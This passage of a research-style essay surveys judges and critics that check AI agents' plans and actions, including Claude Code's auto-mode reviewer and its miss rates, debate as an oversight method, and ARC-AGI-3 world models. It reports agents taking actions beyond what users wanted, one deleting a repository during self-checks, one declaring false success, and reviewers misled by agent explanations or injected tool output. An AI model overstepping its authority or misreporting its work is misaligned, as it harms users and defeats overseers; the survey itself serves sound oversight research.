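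GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate call to GPT-4 criticised it. If the critic accepted the answer, the system stopped. Otherwise GPT-4 was shown all its earlier attempts and their criticisms and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the critic with a sound verifier, a program whose verdicts are always right. For the planning problems they used VAL, the validator that follows a plan step by step. These are the shares of 100 problems that each arrangement solved.

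| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no critic | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 as critic | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, says only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, names every error | not tried | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Same question up to 15 times, sound verifier picks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
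| Same question up to 25 times, sound verifier picks | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

GPT-4's criticism made the results worse on three of the four sets, mainly because it rejected correct answers and the system went on to worse ones. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72% of the time, whereas a critic that rejected every colouring would have been right 76% of the time. Some of its criticisms cited connections that did not exist in the graph. Its criticism helped in ordinary Blocksworld, where it rejected only 15% of the correct plans and accepted 19% of the wrong ones.

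Stechly and colleagues then removed parts of the sound verifier's criticism to find out which parts mattered. Outside Blocksworld, the single word "wrong" worked about as well as a list of every error. Finally, they removed all criticism and gave GPT-4 the same question repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain, so the verifier had helped chiefly by recognising correct answers.

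The paper describes the differences between the levels of criticism as very small, but in Blocksworld the difference is large. Naming the first error raised the share of solved problems from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% for repeated guessing. So a planner that understands its task reasonably well can use specific criticism, such as an explanation of which action is impossible and why.

The same research group had already based a design on earlier versions of these results. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose having a language model suggest plans and a set of external critics check them. Each critic covers one aspect of the plan, and its objections go into the model's next prompt. Some critics are sound programs like VAL, and others can be human experts. The plan goes ahead when no critic objects, much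 as NASA's mission planners collect "no objection" certificates from several specialists. For the database migration, one critic could calculate the copying time and another could compare the lists of tables.

In this design, the language model also translates plans into the format each critic needs and drafts the description of actions and effects that a validator like VAL uses. People correct this description once, and the validator can then use it for many plans. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to write the verifier, or the simulator used instead.

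The claim that language models cannot plan or verify plans at all is now out of date. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to reason planned much better, though still unreliably on large or disguised problems. Their own trials give less support for adding a critic. When agents acted step by step, those with a critic did no better than a plain agent built on the same model.

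### Whole plans before execution

A judge built on a different, stronger model can do better. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* tested plan judges on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require an agent to choose and use many tools. The judge checked whether the plan was complete, whether the agent could carry out its steps, and whether the steps were in a workable order. If the judge found a specific defect, the planner revised the plan, up to twice. The same model, MiniMax-M2.7, carried out every plan.

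| Planner | Judge | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | None | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% |

GPT-5.4 was both the better planner and the better judge. Having the weaker model check the stronger one's plans lowered the success rate by 5 points. The best team also cost less to run than one with GPT-5.4 as the planner, because reviewing a short plan takes less computation than writing it. But a judge that could have written a better plan may suggest its own ideas as well as raise objections, so fault-finding may not account for all of GLM-5.1's 14-point gain.

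*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how many errors a judge finds. The researchers took 100 recorded sequences of household actions, for tasks such as making a sandwich or setting a table. A judge marked steps to remove from each sequence and described missing steps. A planner then edited the sequence and returned it to the judge, for up to five rounds. The researchers had marked the errors by hand, so they could calculate recall (the share of errors that the judge found) and precision (the share of its objections that were right).

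| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, several rounds | Precision, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | not tried | not tried |

The ranges cover four planners. Switching planners changed a judge's recall by at most 6 points, and the choice of judge mattered more. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed a third of the errors, while o4-mini found more errors but raised more false alarms. In one false alarm, on a sequence for setting a table, the judge marked the second instruction to pick up a plate for removal, although the person was fetching a second plate. Judges tended to miss inefficiencies that spanned many steps, such as picking up an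 object long before using it.

These figures come from an easier task than judging a planner's forecast. The plans were recordings of what people had already done, being cleaned up as training data for robots. Nobody carried out the edited versions to see whether they worked. Many of the errors, such as picking up a remote control while cooking, were also visible in the text, unlike the table missing from the backup.

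According to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), its coding agent Jules has a second agent that criticises and refines every plan that no person will review, before Jules runs any code. Google says this cut task failure rates by 9.5% in actual use. The three-sentence announcement does not give the number of tasks, the comparison behind the figure or the original failure rate. If 20% of tasks had failed before, a relative reduction of 9.5% would bring that down to about 18%.

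A judge can also assess a plan's predicted results instead of its text. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a critic for robot plans that checks a world model's prediction of each plan's outcome and rejects plans predicted to miss the goal. With this critic, the robot never executed an incorrect plan, while the other methods did so in 5% to 7% of episodes. With a different world model, however, the critic could not verify 38% of the plans within the allowed number of attempts, and the robot carried them out anyway. Those unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time and the verified ones 59%, so the critic's approval no longer indicated that a plan was more likely to succeed.

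Even a formal check of the plan may change little if the agent departs from the plan or the plan omits something important. *Soteria* (2026) tested such a check on customer-service tasks for an airline. With GPT-5.4-mini, checking the plan before execution raised success from 44% to 46% and reduced rule violations from 13 to 10. With a Gemini model, success stayed at 32% and violations fell from 27 to 24. Splitting the plans into smaller parts and then enforcing the rules while the agent acted reduced violations to zero with both models and raised success to 60% and 62%.

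### Single actions before the agent takes them

The most widely used judges review one action at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve most commands, and they got into the habit of clicking "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a separate reviewer, built on another copy of a Claude model, makes most of these decisions instead. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. The reviewer checks most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites.

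The review has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. The second reasons about an action at length, but only if the first flags it. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions from its staff's sessions, real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and invented attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
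| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but causes more misses. The 17% amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of the user's consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

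The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving an action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer did worse on the actions that had gone too far when Anthropic left this material in. In the database case, such a reviewer would not see the log entry that misled the planner, but, like Chrome's critic, it also could not find the missing table.

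How good a judge has to be depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, in which one ordinary permission request per session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code.

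People look harder at whole plans than at single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were presumably sound but not what the user wanted. Still, if a reviewer checked the single actions, people could have more attention for the plans.

An independent trial of action reviewers had much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests did not specify how far the agent could go. One request was to remove old experiment files from a range of tickets, with no mention that only the user's own files were meant. The agents' reviewers approved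 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went too far. They were hardly more likely to block these actions than permitted ones. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, while Qwen Code's blocked 20% of the forbidden actions and 31% of the permitted ones.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not solve the problem. Codex missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one because the stronger model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

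Google has published less about the User Alignment Critic in Chrome's browsing agent. When the critic vetoes an action, according to Parker, it sends the planning model the reason, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user. A variant of the critic screens new websites for relevance to the task before the agent may open them. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature, which also needs a person's approval for contracts and mass emails. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the critic stops a sound action or lets a harmful one through.

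### Finished work before anyone accepts it

The broadest comparison of a separate critic with self-checking concerns work that an agent has already done. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. The agent checked its own work in 13 of them, and a separate critic checked it in the other four. The tests used seven models and about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts at each task. Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified contains real faults from software projects. The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

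| Type of check | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to check the work | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Self-check when the agent tries to finish | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less to run than most of the models it reviewed. It started with a fresh context, received the task and had access to the agent's working environment, where it could run tests but was not allowed to change the work. The agent then used the critic's findings to make repairs.

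In one task, an agent rewrote an old COBOL program in Python and confirmed that the new version handled valid and invalid transactions. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL original leaves out, so the records had the wrong format. The agent reproduced and fixed the fault, and its program passed the benchmark's tests. Without a critic, the same model had declared success but failed the task.

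The total cost, including the critic and the repairs, was 1.13 to 1.25 times that of an unchecked agent on Terminal-Bench and 1.00 to 1.04 times on SWE-bench. The best self-check gained almost as much as the best critic on SWE-bench (6.2 points against 6.6). But it was one of the designs that reject the agent's work and tell it to continue, which cost about one and a half times as much as no check. Reminders were the cheapest option, reducing the total cost on SWE-bench by 11% to 15%, but they also helped less.

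Self-checking could do damage too. One agent, told at the start to test its work, deleted a code repository to prepare for another test and lost a component that the task required. Another left its test files in the finished product. The critic could not do this kind of damage directly because it had no permission to change anything.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two types of critic. A task-first critic derived its tests from the task's requirements alone, while a claim-guided critic also used the agent's assumptions and claims about its work. Each type saw either the agent's changes alone or the changes and the full record of its work. The agent's claims can help a critic by directing it to assumptions worth testing, but they can also keep it from testing anything the agent never considered, much as a trusted wrong answer misled the physics judges.

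| What the critic saw | Starting point | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only | Task and claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes only | Task alone | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes and full record | Task and claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Changes and full record | Task alone | +9.5 | +3.9 |

The task-first critic looks slightly better in three of the four comparisons and worse in the fourth, but one of the three is doubtful. On Terminal-Bench, the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes reached 62.7%, slightly more than the 62.0% of its task-first counterpart. Its gain appears smaller because Zhang and colleagues measured it against a higher baseline, 56.8% instead of 55.1%. The results therefore don't settle whether a judge should see the planner's claims. The full record didn't help consistently either, and it made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive.

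The averages combine very different results for different models. Across the 56 combinations of model, critic and benchmark, accuracy rose in 45, stayed the same in six and fell in five. The largest falls were 3.4 points, for GLM-5.2 with one critic and DeepSeek V4-Flash with another, both on SWE-bench. Each combination had fewer than 100 attempts, so three fewer successes would produce a fall that large, and it may be due to chance. False alarms could also lower accuracy by leading the agent to "repair" correct work. The gains on SWE-bench depend heavily on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 14 to 21 points. Without it, the four critics' average gains would be 1.9 to 4.8 points.

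More reviewing helped on average. On Terminal-Bench, agents solved 62.7% of tasks with a single review, 66.1% with four successive reviews, and 65.8% with four critics working in parallel. The parallel critics cost about a fifth less than the successive reviews because the agent revised its work only once. The effect again differed between models, as a second review raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

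This critic started after the agent had run its commands, so it could test what they had produced and never had to predict anything. To benefit from such a critic, the company in the database case would first have to do a test run of the whole migration on copies.

### Conditions that the trials share

Most of these trials gave the judge a clear standard to apply. The main exception is the trial by Yang and colleagues, who also measured how much the missing standard mattered. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The researchers added one sentence to each request, such as one that let the agent delete only files that were in the development area, belonged to a named user and were part of a named component, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

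| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ a little from the earlier ones because the reviewers don't always make the same decision twice. The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed a forbidden action. But Yang and colleagues took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A manager who asks for a database to be moved overnight may not know which unstated conditions matter.

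A stated rule is also of little use if the judge cannot tell whether an action breaks it. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. Nine models given the same test and told the rules missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when that output was hidden and 4% when they could see it. Hiding tool output from Claude Code's reviewer protects it from an attacker's instructions, but also makes some forbidden actions harder for it to recognize.

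In most of the trials, failing to catch a bad action did no lasting harm. The coding agents worked in disposable environments, the household judge edited recordings, and the dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's testers never ran. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves. Judges can also give too much weight to how easily a mistake could be undone. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. For 15 of those, it gave reasons that included the action being reversible, limited or small.

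Finally, a program could grade most of the coding work as soon as it was finished. A program that can decide whether work is right may also be able to do much of the judging. In a small pilot, Afoud and Wu (*VReAct*, 2026) tested a weak model on five difficult questions. Without checks, the model answered none of the questions in ten attempts. With checks and no separate planning stage, it answered in eight of ten attempts and declined in the other two. Simple programmed rules made eight of the nine corrections in the study, and an AI judge made at most one.

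Zhang and colleagues also tried tasks without an automatic grade, such as building a playable game or an interactive chart. People compared the results without knowing which agent had a critic. They preferred the reviewed version by 13 to 24 percentage points, while self-checking made almost no difference. So a critic can also help with work that a program can't grade. But neither the human raters nor the grading programs could penalize an agent for losses that appear only weeks later.

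## Why checking details may not refute the theory behind a plan

A planner may believe that a migration is safe if every tool involved reports success. If its backup turns out to lack the invoices table, the planner can add the table and keep this theory, because the theory alone did not imply that the backup would contain invoices. That prediction also depended on background assumptions, such as that somebody had kept the backup job's list of tables up to date.

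Let T be the theory, A₁ to Aₙ the background assumptions, and O what the planner expects to observe. Then

(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) ⇒ O

If O is false, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but we cannot tell which from logic alone. The planner can keep T and give up an assumption.

### Deciding what to blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a failed prediction counts against the whole group of theories that a test relies on. A physicist who tests a hypothesis about light, for example, also relies on theories of lenses, mirrors and clocks. Duhem thought that physicists use "good sense" to decide what to give up, and that no rule can replace it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only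 as a corporate body". He thought people could keep any belief by changing enough of their others, if necessary by dismissing an observation as a hallucination.

Quine's argument is about what logic allows, but some of the choices logic allows are much more reasonable than others. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in the planner's theory and 60% confident in the background assumption behind each check. A check never fails if both are true, and fails half the time otherwise. The chance of a failure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% if the theory is true and 50% if it is false, so each failure multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

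| Failed checks | Confidence in the theory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 19% |

After the first failure, confidence in the assumption behind that check drops from 60% to 13%, so the planner is right to blame the assumption. After the third failure, the theory is more likely to be false than true. A passed check multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so the judge has to count passed checks too.

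A judge can follow Dennett's advice to notice how often a plan needs correcting by keeping a single record of failed checks for all the plans that rest on the same theory. If it treats each revised plan as a new case, it will blame a different assumption each time and never question the theory. Each check must also depend on a different assumption, because four failures with the same cause are no stronger evidence against the theory than one failure.

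### Neptune and Vulcan

Scientists can always rescue a theory by adding background assumptions, so Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that they accept a new assumption only if it makes the whole system easier to refute. If the planner explains the missing table as a one-off glitch, it breaks this rule, because no observation could count against the explanation. The planner could instead reply that the job's list of tables dates from before the company had invoices, and the judge could check the list's date.

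Scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos judged a whole series of such adjustments. He called the series progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain facts already known.

Astronomers tried the same rescue twice in the nineteenth century. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

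In 1859, Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was moving faster than Newton's law predicted, by 38 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. He again proposed unseen matter, and astronomers searched inside Mercury's orbit for a planet they named Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. The error this time was in Newton's law. In 1915, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the excess, by then measured at 43 arcseconds, without a new planet.

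Both rescues satisfied Popper's rule, because astronomers could test each one by looking for the planet it proposed. No one in 1859 could have known from the form of the rescues that the second would fail. A judge therefore can't simply forbid a planner to rescue its theory, but it also shouldn't accept a repair just because the plan now passes the check it failed. It can ask what else the repair predicts and test that. Even so, astronomers kept Newton's law for decades after the searches for Vulcan began to fail, because they had no better theory and the law worked almost everywhere else. The company has an easier choice, since it can postpone the deletion until it knows more.

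Some theories are never put to such a test. In *Fake Causality*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. In his account, the chemists did not predict that a flame in a closed container would go out. They watched it go out and then explained that the air had filled up with phlogiston. Several readers object that the theory did predict that burning substances lose mass, and that the failure of this prediction helped to end the theory. Another recalls that defenders rescued the theory by claiming phlogiston was lighter than air. Whoever is right about the history, the remedy is to write down a prediction before looking at the result, because a planner that explains last night's log after reading it has not predicted anything.

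### What the judge takes for granted

A check also depends on how the judge interprets an observation. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that what people observe depends partly on what they already believe. An astronomer in Paris recorded Neptune on 8 May 1795, taking it for a star. When he looked again two days later, it had moved. Stars don't move noticeably in two days, so he concluded his first measurement was wrong. He missed the planet, which Galle found 51 years later.

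The judge in the database case can make the same kind of mistake. When it restored the backup, it explained the 50 customers missing from the copy as rows added since the backup ran. That is reasonable if the company's customers are active during the day, but if some of the 50 signed up at three in the morning, their sign-ups are evidence that people use the database at night, when the planner intends to move it. A judge that shares the planner's belief that nights are quiet, perhaps because both learned it from similar text, will dismiss this evidence as normal growth.

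Suppose the judge misses it. The backup runs at 1 a.m. and contains every table. The copy matches the backup row for row, the new server has plenty of space, and at 5 a.m. the applications switch over without an error. Every check correctly passes. But customers abroad have been placing orders all night, and those from the four hours between the backup and the switch exist only on the old server, which the planner then deletes. The planner's mistake was to frame the task as moving a fixed set of records when the company needed it to move a database in use.

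The judge could find this flaw by comparing the live database with the new server just before the deletion. A formal search would also find it if the permitted situations included a customer ordering at 3 a.m. Both methods require somebody to consider first that the data might change overnight, and more checks of the original four steps would not help with that.

### A flaw in one step of a thousand

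Even a judge with the right framing may be unable to find the bad step. Suppose a plan rests on an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge with time to check 20 steps, chosen at random, has a 2% chance of finding the error. If ten steps are wrong, its chance of finding at least one is still about 18%.

Debate between two AI systems was meant to solve this. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the claim is simple enough for a person to check. If each claim splits into ten, three rounds narrow the whole argument to one step out of a thousand, but the challenger has to know which claim to pick in each round.

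In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how checking details can fail to refute a flawed argument, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, but in which neither can find the flaw with a feasible amount of computation. The human judge cannot reward an honest challenger for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a long argument that is sound. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

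One 2024 reply requires the debater to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. An honest debater can then win without enormous computation, but for a large computer program it would have to document how and why every piece of code works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead make the prover responsible for finding an error. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins. A prover therefore gains nothing from an argument whose flaw even it cannot find, because the estimator can give the prover's claims low probabilities and the prover cannot show which one is unreasonable. The researchers prove that the estimator can assign such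 probabilities with computation comparable to the prover's.

The drawback is that some sound arguments lose. The guarantee for an honest prover covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 independent steps to work.

| Probability that each step works | Probability that the plan works |
|---|---|
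| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.004% |

Nobody can estimate a step's reliability finely enough to tell these rows apart, so the argument is unstable, and the estimator can defeat it even if every step is sound. Now suppose three independent tests each catch a missing table 90% of the time, so that all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If each test catches it only 80% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, and the conclusion barely changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a programmer supplies enough tests to show that the code probably works, even though no single test is conclusive.

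The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by redefining stability. The result concerns idealised debaters, and it helps only if the prover can find at least one stable way to argue for a true claim. If the prover can't, the procedure rejects the claim, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

### Theories that run ahead of the evidence

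Rejecting whatever lacks firm support would also have stopped some people who were right. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) gives the example of powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte concluded that a flying machine was impossible after observing that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and that the heaviest ones took off with difficulty. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin agreed. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed publicly in 1903. *The New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

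Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry, where a belief is stronger than the existing evidence justifies. They argue that such beliefs are essential to new knowledge because they lead people to look for evidence nobody has collected yet. LeConte studied the weight of birds, while the Wrights studied how birds position their wings in a turn. A theory of flight determined which facts about birds were relevant. A judge that compared the Wrights' plan with the record of past attempts would have vetoed it.

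Felin and Holweg concede that they chose the example of the Wrights opportunistically. Many other inventors built machines that never flew, so the Wrights' success doesn't show how often a judge should let such people carry on. Felin and Holweg also admit that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is a delusion or ahead of its time.

The Wrights ignored less evidence than the example suggests. They asked the Smithsonian Institution for records of earlier attempts and looked for the cause of each failure. They divided flight into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering) and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. According to Felin and Holweg, these tests showed that some of Lilienthal's data overestimated lift. This was thorough bottom-up checking. The Wrights kept believing that flight was possible while giving up one detailed belief after another about how to achieve it,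 and each change produced a wing they could test.

A judge can allow this by treating permission to test separately from permission to act. It might give a theory a 5% chance of being true and still approve a wind-tunnel experiment, which would do little harm if the theory were false. It would need much better evidence before approving a flight with a person on board, or before letting a planner delete the only copy of a database.

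Felin and Holweg also argue that people form theories and then intervene in the world to test them, while AI systems extrapolate from past data. For example, a language model trained on the texts of Galileo's time would repeat that the sun circles the earth, because most of the texts did. This may describe a model that only answers from its training text, but it is a worse fit for an agent that can run experiments. Some recent agents form a theory from a few observations and choose their next action to test it. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, still lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether AI will need such reasoning to do strategy well.

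### Theories written as programs

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that tests whether an agent can work out unfamiliar rules. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of possible actions, with no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. A level completed in as many actions as the human baseline earns 100 points, and one that takes twice as many earns 25, so an agent loses points by trying everything.

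In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), an agent writes its theory of each game as a Python program. The program contains rules for what each action does and draws the predicted next screen. Whenever the agent changes the program, it is supposed to replay all its recorded actions through the new version and compare the predicted screens with the real ones. To carry out a plan, the agent can use a tool that takes one action at a time and stops at the first screen that differs from the prediction. The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41% with GPT-5.4.

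This arrangement leaves the planner much less freedom to rescue its theory. The agent can still change any rule after a failed prediction, but the new program must also reproduce every earlier screen. A change made only to fit the latest screen will often make the program get earlier ones wrong.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared versions of the agent with and without the checks to find out how much the checks contributed. One version kept its theory in ordinary words. Another wrote a program and regularly simplified it. A third did the same, but it also had tools for replaying the record, and its program had to match the record exactly. None of the versions had to stop a plan when a prediction failed.

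| Model and reasoning effort | Theory in words | Program, no replay tools | Program with replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tried | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tried | 98.8 |

The version with replay checks scored highest every time, though sometimes by less than a point or two. It used about two to three and a half times as much computing power as the version that kept its theory in words. It also received templates that the others lacked, so the checks may not explain all of its lead. Each score comes from a single run through the games. A stronger model usually made more difference than the checks did.

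A program can reproduce the whole record and still be wrong about what comes next. One game shows the player's remaining moves as a bar of 64 cells but hides the actual number. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, calculate which starting allowances fit the bar. After one move it shrinks to 63 cells, which fits any allowance from 43 to 127 moves. After the second it drops to 61, which leaves 43 to 51. The true allowance is 50, but nine programs, one for each of these allowances, match every screen so far and disagree about when the game will end.

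Accuracy about the past was also a poor guide to success. Lehmann and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 games in four arrangements. They measured how often the program correctly predicted the next screen before the agent acted.

| Who maintains the program | Next screen predicted correctly | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no program) | not applicable | 79.1 | $6,110 |
| The player, when it chooses | 13.9% | 85.4 | $7,660 |
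| A second agent, when the player asks | 16.2% | 88.5 | about $6,510 |
| A second agent, automatically after a failed check | 88.1% | 83.1 | about $9,020 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs, but the agent scored lower with it than with either of the other two arrangements that used a program. The differences among those three could easily come from the choice of games. The repaired programs were also in working order before only 52% of the actions, compared with 84% to 89% for the others. Still, the results provide no evidence that enforcing accuracy on every detail improves plans.

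In one game, during the run where the player asked for help, the second agent wrote a program that repeatedly reproduced all the observed movements of a gripper and some blocks. Neither agent knew the goal, so they guessed from a picture on the screen that the blocks had to form a row, then a column, then several variations. The program found a way to reach each arrangement, but none of these arrangements completed the level. After 314 actions the agent had not finished a single level, although the run with automatic repair finished all eight. The program's predictions about movement were all correct while the guesses about the goal were wrong, much as every step of the migration worked and the night's orders still disappeared.

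In another game, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that it could safely enter a cell with a moving patrol in it because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but because touching the patrol from the side destroyed it. A judge that checked only whether the move was safe would have counted this as a success for the theory. Comparing whole screens exposed the mistake. After the agent corrected the rule, its program matched all 168 recorded changes and found a 12-step route that finished the level.

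The same model also made a change that Lakatos would have called progressive. In a game with moving pistons, its program had every piston extend downwards. A search through all 6,888 situations reachable in the program found no way to win, so something in the theory had to be wrong. The agent guessed that each piston extends away from the surface that holds it. The first move of its new plan tested this guess, and the pistons looked as predicted. The agent noted that it had still not seen a piston carry anything upwards, and its twelfth move tested this. It finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

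Agents do not always question their theory in this way. Rodionov suspects that some of his agent's failures came from committing too early to a wrong program and then refining it. He suggests keeping several rival programs and choosing actions for which they predict different results. In the later study, he restored a prompt instructing agents that kept losing a level to consider what their theory might be missing and make a different plan. The score rose from 74.8 to 82.0, but he had also made the game software faster, so the prompt's own effect is unknown.

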